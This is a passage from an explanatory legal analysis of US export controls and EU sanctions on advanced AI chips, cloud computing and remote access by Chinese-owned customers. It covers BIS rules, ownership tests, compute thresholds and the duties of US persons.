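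The performance test is easy to apply to a well-known product such as the H100 but much harder with an unknown design. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may have to rely on its customer's description of what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why BIS no longer considered this enough. A contract may prevent the foundry from studying the design, and performance can be difficult to judge even with the design file. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order modest chips and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

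BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in entry 3A090 and are for data centres. It can overcome the presumption if the designer is approved or authorised, or if an approved company packages the chip and the chip is checked. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed some of these options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A small Chinese design below the threshold can therefore still need a licence because nobody can prove its performance in a way that BIS accepts.

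A Chinese chip could fall outside these rules if its makers used none of the specified American technology, software or equipment. It would not meet the production test, so its speed and destination would not matter. In 2025, BIS's own assessment was that exceeding its performance thresholds without American technology was "extremely challenging". That will probably become less true as China develops its own chipmaking equipment, and the US claim to jurisdiction based on the technology's origin will weaken as factories replace American machines.

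However, a provider cannot assume that buying China's current chips avoids US law. In May 2025, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, because their makers had probably used American technology or equipment in breach of the EAR.

### Resale and installation

US jurisdiction over an advanced chip continues after the first sale. The licence requirements apply to later reexports and in-country transfers as well as to the original shipment, whether or not the new owner has agreed to them. Morrison Foerster note that the new control on data centres applies even if the person holding the item took no part in the original transaction.

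In the running example, the Singaporean provider might sell its 1,000 chips to a Malaysian company that keeps them in the same building but becomes their new end user. The November rule requires a licence for transactions within Malaysia as well as shipments to it, so the sale would probably need one unless the buyer qualified for the American exemption. Shipping the chips to Germany instead would be a reexport. They would still be subject to the EAR, but their destination alone would not require a licence.

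Installing a chip in a server does not remove US jurisdiction either. A server containing Taiwanese-made chips normally falls under entry 4A090 or a related entry, and the advanced computing rule can cover the whole machine. If the chips are of US origin, the original ground for jurisdiction also remains. A company therefore gains little by sending chips abroad as parts and assembling the servers there.

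US jurisdiction is more persistent for advanced chips than for most foreign-made goods. Some foreign direct product rules cover only particular countries or users, so an item can come under US jurisdiction or leave it as it changes hands. The test in section 734.9(h) applies worldwide, so an advanced chip remains under US jurisdiction even if its destination changes. BIS could still change the rule, or raise the performance threshold until an older chip no longer met it.

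### Does jurisdiction over a chip cover what it computes?

BIS's jurisdiction over a chip does not by itself extend to the computation done on it, because starting a training run is not an export, a reexport or a transfer.

The advanced computing rule covers only particular kinds of items, such as chips and computers above the thresholds, so it does not cover a cloud service or the result of a calculation. A lawyer might still argue that the computation is a foreign direct product, because the 2001 text of the Code of Federal Regulations counted "processes and services" among the possible direct products of American technology or software. That argument is slightly stronger under the Entity List rule, which covers a wider range of products, but BIS would have to abandon its own account of cloud computing to use it.

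The EAR does restrict the use of a chip if someone broke the rules to obtain it and the user knows this. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store, sell or service an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a smuggler took the 1,000 chips to Malaysia without a required licence, a provider that knew this could not lawfully run them. A customer who knew might also be liable.

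### The short history of the control on model weights

For a time, the EAR also controlled the weights of trained AI models, the most valuable thing these chips produce. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the weights were worth protecting because developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can work it out. Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips.

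The AI Diffusion Rule created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some of its partners. BIS wanted developers to store such weights abroad only under strict security conditions because it was concerned about theft, even in allied countries.

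The rule also included a foreign direct product rule for model weights trained abroad on controlled chips. This was the closest BIS came to extending its jurisdiction from a chip to the product of its computation. It is good evidence that the ordinary rules did not already do so, since BIS would then have had little reason to write a special one.

The threshold was too high to cover a cluster like the one in the running example. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the 1,000 chips would together perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and take almost eight years to reach 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do it in about a month.

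The control took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to apply for a licence under it. In November 2026, BIS confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced" and formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the parts that BIS removed.

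Some models are still subject to US export law, even though the control list no longer has a general entry for model weights. An item can be subject to the EAR without its own entry on the list, and unpublished weights held in the United States are subject to it because of their location. BIS can also impose narrower requirements, as the Commerce Department reportedly did in its letter to Anthropic about two named models. But if the Shanghai company's subsidiary trains its own model in Malaysia and downloads the weights to China, the American origin of the chips does not make that download an export under US law.

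## When does it matter where the customer is, or who owns it?

Under US chip rules, who owns a cloud customer now matters more than where the customer is. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned customer. The requirement applies wherever the customer's engineers log in from.

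### Three ways to assign a customer to a country

The simplest test is where the user logs in from. A provider can see the internet address of each connection, but users can easily disguise it. An engineer in Shanghai who connects through a private network in Singapore appears to be in Singapore.

Another test is the customer's place of incorporation, the country under whose law the company exists. The place of incorporation is usually a matter of public record, but a company can set up a foreign subsidiary cheaply and quickly. A rule based only on incorporation would treat the customer in the running example as Singaporean.

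US chip rules rely mainly on the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. They cover any entity that has its own headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Either one is enough, as these hypothetical customers show:

| Customer | Logs in from | Incorporated in | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
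| Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary (the running example) | China | Singapore | China | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, with engineers in Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | China | Yes |
| Cayman Islands company run from Beijing | Anywhere | Cayman Islands | China | Yes |
| German company's subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai | China | China | Germany | Yes |
| Californian company with some staff in Shanghai | China | United States | United States | No |

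The test covers the German company's subsidiary because the subsidiary is headquartered in China. It does not cover the Californian company, although other US controls, such as those on military uses, might. A start-up whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore would also fall outside the test if it had no Chinese parent. A provider may struggle to judge whether such a move is genuine, because a registered address is weak evidence of where the managers work.

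### How BIS came to use the parent's headquarters

The chip controls of October 2022 depended mainly on destination, so a Chinese company could still buy chips for a data centre in another country. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed this from 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence for chips sent abroad for a company with a Chinese parent. In section 744.23, as it stood in January 2025, BIS gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China and operating elsewhere, so it was already considering cloud companies, but only as buyers of chips.

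BIS then applied the test to some of its licence exceptions, which let companies make certain shipments without applying for a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) extended the limits on an exception for replacement parts to companies, "wherever located", with headquarters or parents in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this change, a Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore might have tried to get controlled chips as spares.

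The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 caused some confusion about the test. It moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the older requirement still applied in every country outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered both the chips and the computers and other products containing them.

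The guidance was more lenient with data centres than with sellers. It did not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using or servicing their chips, at least "until further notice from BIS". According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, BIS could enforce the requirement on a strict liability basis, without having to prove that the seller knew about the Chinese parent. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

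### Buying in China or abroad

Under a January 2026 policy, Chinese companies can face stricter US export licensing abroad than at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews some exports to users in China and Macau case by case, but it still presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The case-by-case review covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

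If the Shanghai company in the running example wanted to buy 1,000 H200s for use in Shanghai, BIS would consider the application on its merits if the exporter met the conditions. If the company's Singapore subsidiary wanted to buy the same chips for use in Malaysia, BIS would presume denial. BIS does not explain this difference in the rule. It may have more control over direct exports, because a laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. The lenient policy does not cover reexports, so a seller could not use it to send chips to China from a warehouse in Singapore.

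The January policy also combines the tests of location and ownership. An applicant must list the intended remote users of bare machines who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A Russian-owned company in Dubai and a French-owned company in Moscow would both go on the list.

Another condition bars a buyer in China that rents out the chips from transferring model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. BIS can therefore use a licence to restrict the transfer of model weights that are not themselves subject to the EAR.

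### Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List

BIS has a separate ownership test for the Entity List, but it was still suspended on 5 December 2026. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a company automatically faces Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS adds their shares together, so two listed companies with 25 percent each would be enough. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again.

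Until then, the restrictions apply only to the listed company and any part of it that is not legally separate, such as a branch, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule*. If the Shanghai company were on the list, its separately incorporated Singapore subsidiary would not automatically face these restrictions. The subsidiary would still need a licence to buy advanced chips, because the headquarters test applies whether or not the parent is on any list.

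The Affiliates Rule could matter more for joint ventures. If a listed Chinese company and a French company each own half of a business run from Paris, it may be unclear whether the business has a Chinese ultimate parent. The listed company's 50 percent share would still be enough for the Affiliates Rule to apply.

### What the remote access rule requires

The remote access rule extends the headquarters test from companies that buy chips to companies that rent them. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may then change it. According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting and did some of it themselves. The text uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires it.

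The new section 744.24 covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Anyone who exports or reexports a covered item, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for customers covered by the headquarters test. This applies worldwide, so a shipment to Germany, which normally needs no licence, needs one if the exporter has this knowledge about the data centre there.

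**Knowledge.** Morrison Foerster explain that the test is what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask whom a data centre will serve. But a seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies would have a defence, which it would not have under strict liability.

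The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This inquiry is wider than the test itself. For example, a Chinese investor with a 20 percent share would normally not be the ultimate parent, but the provider is still supposed to find out about the investor. In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that they did not need to ask about their customers' nationality.

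The rule covers both direct and indirect access. If the Singaporean provider rents its chips to a reseller, and the reseller rents them to the Shanghai company's subsidiary, the subsidiary has indirect access. The words "to or for" also seem to cover a middleman who runs the computations and passes the results to a Chinese client. A provider that sells through resellers will therefore want contracts that require the resellers to disclose their customers.

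According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the provider gave the subsidiary 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, neither site would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would if they were linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

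It is less clear whether BIS counts each customer separately. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. None comes close to the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A cautious provider would count all ten companies' H100s together until BIS clarifies the point.

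**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This could spare much of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and video companies abroad. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, and a provider that rents out bare machines may not be able to tell which its customer is doing. It would probably have to rely on the customer's promises or install some kind of monitoring.

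Losing the de minimis rule for American content in foreign machines under section 744.24 probably matters little for Taiwanese-made chips, because the advanced computing rule already covers them.

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of denial. Under the January policy, however, it presumes denial if the Singapore subsidiary wants to buy chips and run them in Malaysia. If a Singaporean provider wants to buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary, BIS would decide case by case. There is some logic to this difference, because the provider keeps possession of the chips and can cut off the subsidiary. But it is still odd, because the subsidiary could do much the same work with the chips either way.

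### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The calculation divides 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip:

Number of chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ (trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation)

Under the EAR, a chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any bit length it supports. This excludes the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip some calculations. The last column of the table gives the smallest whole number of chips needed to exceed the threshold.

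| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Chip just below the January 2026 limit | – | – | 21,000 | 572 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, so three full racks exceed the threshold. The 1,000 H100s in the running example have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The Singaporean provider could rent 757 of them to the subsidiary without reaching 12 million, but not all 1,000.

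These clusters are small for AI training. At the speed assumed earlier for the running example, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. The rule therefore affects many customers who could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. BIS can partly answer this objection, because it says it is also concerned about running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can run a model for many users.

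TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting more than 250 times as much computing. The threshold will also cover smaller clusters as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold's level and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues in the public comments.

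### Why a change of customer can count as a transfer

BIS licenses the movement of the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. This is fairly conventional when the chips are still on their way to Malaysia.

Chips that have already arrived are a harder case. Suppose the Singaporean provider installs its 1,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later agrees to rent them all to the Shanghai company's subsidiary. The chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner, but BIS treats the change of customer as an in-country transfer and requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a licence.

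A change of end use can be an in-country transfer, and section 744.24 defines one end use as use in a data centre that serves covered customers above the threshold. On this reading, a provider that starts serving them has changed the end use of its chips, as a factory would if it switched a machine from making car parts to missile parts.

A provider might object that the chips' end use hasn't changed, since they are still in a data centre that rents out computing power. Its new contract is for a service, and BIS's opinions from 2009 to 2014 put such services outside the EAR. The provider could also argue that if a new tenant were enough to transfer the chips, replacing a Korean tenant with a Japanese one might also be a transfer, and transfers of advanced chips within Malaysia now need a licence whoever the customer is. BIS has not suggested that such a change of tenant needs a licence. It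 can answer that only the end use defined in section 744.24 matters, but then there is a transfer mainly because BIS has defined it that way.

The courts may not settle this soon. Congress exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, and largely from the ordinary route for challenging regulations in court. A provider might be able to challenge a rule only after BIS tried to penalize it, and few companies that depend on American chips will want to risk that.

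### Services that began before the rule

Data centres already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The wording suggests that a pending application would not be enough, which is a problem because the government's normal timetable for deciding an application can also run to 90 days. BIS separately gave qualifying shipments of chips already in transit a conditional 30-day grace period.

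The 90-day requirement fits poorly with the rest of the rule. If a service has continued unchanged since before 19 November, nobody has shipped a chip or changed its end use, so it is hard to identify a transaction for BIS to license. This may be why BIS warns such providers that they will "face future export restrictions" rather than threatening a fine for the existing service. The warning is still serious for a provider that expects to buy more chips.

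BIS has also made statements about whether earlier deployments were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Their legality matters because a data centre's owner could violate General Prohibition Ten by running chips today if it knows they were originally shipped illegally.

The requirement introduced in 2023 covers chips sent abroad "for" an entity with a Chinese parent, and it does not expressly require the entity to own or receive them. If a provider built a data centre to order for a single Chinese customer, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" that customer from the start.

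But the regulation's own example is a Chinese cloud provider, not a foreign provider's Chinese customer. Wiley Rein's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where sending the chips themselves would have required a licence. BIS also called the November rule's restrictions "new" and "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the conduct they cover was not already illegal. BIS's argument therefore looks weak for an ordinary provider with many customers, but it is more plausible for a data centre planned, financed and filled with chips for one Chinese tenant.

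### Data centres in the United States

The rule probably does not stop a Chinese-owned company from renting chips in the United States, although BIS's wording is inconsistent. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section refers to data centres "wherever located".

The way the rule works favours the narrower reading. As in the earlier example of chips rented in Virginia, there would be no export, reexport or in-country transfer for section 744.24 to apply to, since bringing chips from Taiwan to Virginia is an import. "Wherever located" may just mean in any foreign country, rather than only in those on a list.

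The phrase could still matter for linked data centres. If a provider connected a site in Virginia to one in Malaysia, BIS might count the chips in Virginia towards the threshold when deciding whether new chips for Malaysia needed a licence.

### The separate requirement for five countries

The November rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips there will be diverted to someone who could not lawfully have bought them. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in section 744.24 does not apply to this requirement.

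The exclusion for American-owned buyers also depends on where a company is headquartered, but it works in the company's favour. It does not remove the licence requirement in section 744.24, so an American provider in Malaysia must still consider who its customers are. The table below applies both requirements to a new shipment of 1,000 H100s, assuming the supplier knows whom the data centre will serve.

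| Provider and site | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean provider in Malaysia | Japanese company | Yes | No |
| Singaporean provider in Malaysia | Shanghai company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| American provider in Malaysia | Japanese company | No, if the seller reports it | No |
| American provider in Malaysia | Shanghai company's subsidiary | No, if the seller reports it | Yes |
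| German provider in Germany | Shanghai company's subsidiary | No | Yes |

The exclusion gives American providers a commercial advantage in all five countries. A Singaporean provider with only Japanese customers needs a licence for every new shipment of advanced chips, even to a data centre in Singapore, while an American competitor there can receive the same chips as soon as they are available.

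## When does the provider's nationality decide?

The provider's nationality matters most when a state controls the cloud service itself, whatever hardware it runs on. The nationality principle lets the state do this without showing that a chip has moved or that the chip's makers used the state's technology. The United States applies this power to cloud services mainly when the work is connected with weapons or military intelligence. The European Union has reportedly gone further against Russia by banning computing services outright.

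### What US persons may not support

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "U.S. persons" may do. According to CSET, the term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, US companies, and anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. It also covers a US company's foreign branches, which are offices abroad that are not separate companies.

A provider's ownership doesn't affect whether it is a US person. If the Shanghai company in the running example set up a cloud business in Delaware, that business would be a US person. The chip rules would still treat it as Chinese when it bought chips abroad, because they depend on the nationality of its ultimate parent.

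US persons need a licence to "support" certain end uses and end users. In the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the main ones are:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries;
- missiles in certain countries, including China;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and complete plants for making their chemical ingredients in most countries;
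- military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran.

Support includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these. Running a cloud service easily fits that description. If an American provider knows that a customer is using its servers to design missiles in China, it needs a licence, even if the servers are in Malaysia and contain no American technology. There is no minimum amount of computing power, so even renting out a few old processors could require a licence.

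BIS's authority is also clearer here than in the dispute over whether a rental is an export, because that authority does not depend on an export. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) explains that the Export Control Reform Act directs the President to control US persons' activities connected with these weapons and with foreign military intelligence services.

The main limit of Section 744.6 is its short list of end uses. CSET points out that "military intelligence" means only the intelligence arms of foreign armed forces, such as the Intelligence Bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department. In December 2022, Congress let BIS extend the control to support for foreign military, security or intelligence services in general. BIS proposed regulations in July 2024, but the August 2026 text still covered only military intelligence. Section 744.6 alone would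 therefore not stop an American provider from renting servers to a Chinese police force for surveillance.

BIS might be able to extend the section to ordinary commercial customers. In 2023, CSET argued that BIS could require US persons to get a licence before using advanced chips to provide services to anyone in China. Chipmaking offers a partial precedent. BIS can "inform" US persons that an activity could involve support for a listed end use, and it has used this power to require licences for servicing some equipment in Chinese chip factories. To do the same for cloud services, BIS would have to explain how renting computers to a Chinese retailer could contribute to weapons or military intelligence.

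### BIS's 2025 guidance on training AI models

BIS (2025) drew part of that connection in a policy statement on 13 May 2025. It said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction in China and the other D:5 countries, or in Macau. It then described three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those places;
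- transferring chips that a provider already has, if the new user will train models for such companies;
- providing support or services, as a US person, that may assist such training.

The third applies directly to American providers. The second anticipated the November 2026 rule by treating some changes in how a data centre uses its chips as in-country transfers.

The statement's scope depends on what a provider must know. Its introduction refers to knowledge that the AI model will be used for military intelligence or weapons, but the descriptions of the three activities mention only knowledge that the training is for a company headquartered in one of the listed places. Read as a whole, the statement does not require a licence for every Chinese customer, because that would leave the introduction's reference to the model's use with no effect.

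Law firms nevertheless warned that the statement increased providers' legal risk. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) says that such guidance, though not a regulation, gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* considers the warning especially relevant to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* concludes that BIS might in some cases treat a provider as having known of a violation because the statement had put it on notice.

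A general warning that Chinese companies could misuse AI models is weak evidence about any particular customer. The EAR's test of knowledge requires at least a high probability of misuse, and the warning does not establish that for a given video company. The warning matters more if the provider has other reasons for suspicion, such as a customer that sells mainly to the Chinese military. A provider that then chose not to ask further questions would find it hard to argue that it lacked knowledge.

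The November 2026 rule does not clearly replace the 2025 statement. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule but does not mention withdrawing the statement. A provider should confirm the statement's status with BIS. Section 744.6 is a regulation and does not depend on the statement.

The 2025 statement covers only training but, unlike the November rule, has no threshold. Suppose an American provider already has 300 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a company it knows is training a model for Chinese military intelligence. The cluster is too small for section 744.24, but the provider needs a licence under section 744.6. The Singaporean provider in the running example would not need one under that section.

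In the statement, BIS also warns that it may add foreign providers to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the providers have not violated the EAR. A Singaporean provider could therefore lose its supply of American chips even if the rules for US persons do not bind it.

### The EU's sanctions on Russia

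EU sanctions can control a cloud service more directly. Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main set of economic sanctions on Russia, applies to everyone within the EU and to citizens of its member states anywhere. It also applies to any company "incorporated or constituted under the law of a Member State", inside or outside the EU, and to any other company for business it does at least partly in the EU.

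The EU's nineteenth sanctions package, adopted on 23 October 2025, reportedly added AI services and high-performance computing to the services that anyone bound by the regulation is barred from providing to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. If so, a French provider could not rent AI chips in Malaysia to a company in Moscow, regardless of who designed the chips, how many there were or what the customer wanted to compute. A Singaporean provider could rent identical chips in Malaysia to the same company without breaking EU law, as long as it did no part of the business in the EU.

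The EU amends these sanctions often, so a provider should check the exact definitions and exceptions in the current consolidated text, especially Article 5n, which contains the bans on services. The regulation protects companies that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it.

The United States has also used sanctions to control cloud services directly. In June 2024, the Treasury Department announced a ban on US persons supplying people in Russia with cloud services for certain business-management and industrial-design software. The ban covered particular kinds of software rather than computing power in general.

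These examples qualify CSET's 2023 claim that no other country has an equivalent of the US controls on US persons. The claim may have been fair for export control law, but the EU already used nationality in its sanctions. Other governments can therefore use the same legal technique, but they have no comparable ban aimed at China. To adopt sanctions of that kind, the EU would need all its member states to agree.

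### Subsidiaries, staff and resellers

Large cloud companies operate through many legal entities, so it can be hard to tell which entity's nationality counts. In the table below, the "home" state is the United States in the second column and an EU member state in the third.

| Arrangement | Whom section 744.6 binds | Whom the EU's Russia sanctions bind |
|---|---|---|
| Home company with a foreign branch | The company | The company |
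| Home company with a separate foreign subsidiary | The parent for its own work, and US persons on the subsidiary's staff and board | The parent for its own work, and EU citizens on the subsidiary's staff and board |
| Foreign provider with home-state citizens on its staff abroad | Those employees | Those employees |
| Foreign provider doing part of the work in the home state | Its offices and staff there | The provider, for that business |

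A foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not a US person if it is a separate company, but CSET notes that its American employees, managers and directors still are. If a Singapore subsidiary signs the contract but the parent's engineers in Seattle keep the servers running, the parent is performing a service itself. It needs a licence if it knows that this work may assist a listed end use.

Since June 2024, the EU has also required European companies to make their "best efforts" to ensure that foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions. This does not make the subsidiary itself subject to EU law, but a French parent could not safely ignore a subsidiary in Dubai that took over its Russian customers.

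American providers' operations in China are harder to classify. Chinese law requires them to work through a local operating partner, and CSET had difficulty determining how far US jurisdiction extends. If the sales operation is really a branch of the American company, section 744.6 covers it. If it belongs to the Chinese partner, the section may cover only individual Americans who take part.

**A foreign provider with American staff** is not a US person, but its American employees are, and they have duties of their own. Suppose the Singaporean provider's sales manager is an American who knows that a customer is working for Chinese military intelligence. She needs a licence to negotiate the contract. Her Singaporean colleague does not, so the company can avoid the licence requirement by giving the colleague the account. CSET warned that controls like these could lead foreign providers to remove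 Americans from their sales and support teams.

The section exempts many Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, but only from the chipmaking controls. An American employed by a French company might therefore be able to service equipment in a Chinese chip factory without a licence, but would need one to run servers for a Chinese missile programme.

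A reseller makes it harder to prove what the provider knew. If an American provider sells capacity in bulk to a Singaporean reseller, the American company may never learn who uses the machines. Its service may still benefit the final customer, but section 744.6 applies only if the company knows this. The United States has a stronger claim when an American company resells a Singaporean provider's capacity, because the American company is a US person and deals with the customer itself.

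### Do providers have to know who their customers are?

Controls on US persons are hard to enforce because American providers have no general duty under the EAR to identify their customers. CSET explained in 2023 that a provider would be liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known about the prohibited use. This can give providers a reason to avoid learning about their customers, although they may not deliberately ignore warning signs.

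The Commerce Department proposed a broader duty in January 2024. American providers of infrastructure as a service would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

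The department does not appear to have adopted a final rule. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training. The first order still provided a basis for checking customers' identities, so the revocation does not fully explain why the proposal stalled.

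BIS has since introduced narrower duties to screen customers through its chip licences and the November 2026 rule, but these depend on transactions in chips. They do not cover an American provider renting out machines already in Virginia, although the 2024 proposal would have done so.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, deals directly with American providers, but accounts of it conflict. The Indian news agency IANS reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Existing law restricts what providers may disclose to the government about their customers, so reporting suspicions may carry legal risk. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) instead says, citing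 the bill's text, that it would require providers to check whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models.

The bill's two sponsors also described it differently. Representative Gottheimer emphasised the "legal clarity" that companies need to report misuse, while Representative Moolenaar said that the bill would require them to verify their users' identity. The bill could do both, but permission to report helps only when a provider already suspects misuse and wants to act, while a duty to check identities would also affect providers that would prefer not to know. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law.

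Even a mandatory check would catch only some evasion, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or front company that has genuine documents from another country. Providers would have to trace ownership as well as confirm names, and they would still find it hard to establish the customer's purpose. CSET considered it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese company is purely commercial, partly because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces.

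### Switching to another provider

The main weakness of regulating by the provider's nationality is that a customer can switch to a provider from another country. American companies ran most of the world's AI cloud regions at the end of 2024, but a customer that loses access to all of them needs only one willing non-American provider.

A provider from a third country can fill this role. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes unproven suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If the United States had controlled only what American providers do, a Singaporean company could have offered the same service legally, provided no US persons knowingly helped.

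Switching is easiest for customers that rent bare machines, because they can install their software elsewhere. It is harder for customers that have built their business around one provider's databases and programming tools, or that need tens of thousands of linked chips at once. A nationality rule can therefore delay a large training project even when other providers exist. The length of the delay depends on how much suitable capacity those providers have and whether they can keep buying chips.

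A rule based on the provider's nationality mostly burdens the regulating state's own companies. CSET noted in 2023 that American providers could lose business to foreign competitors while Chinese customers continued to get computing power. An American provider can't easily give up its nationality, and moving the contract to a foreign subsidiary helps only if the parent and its American staff take no part in the service.

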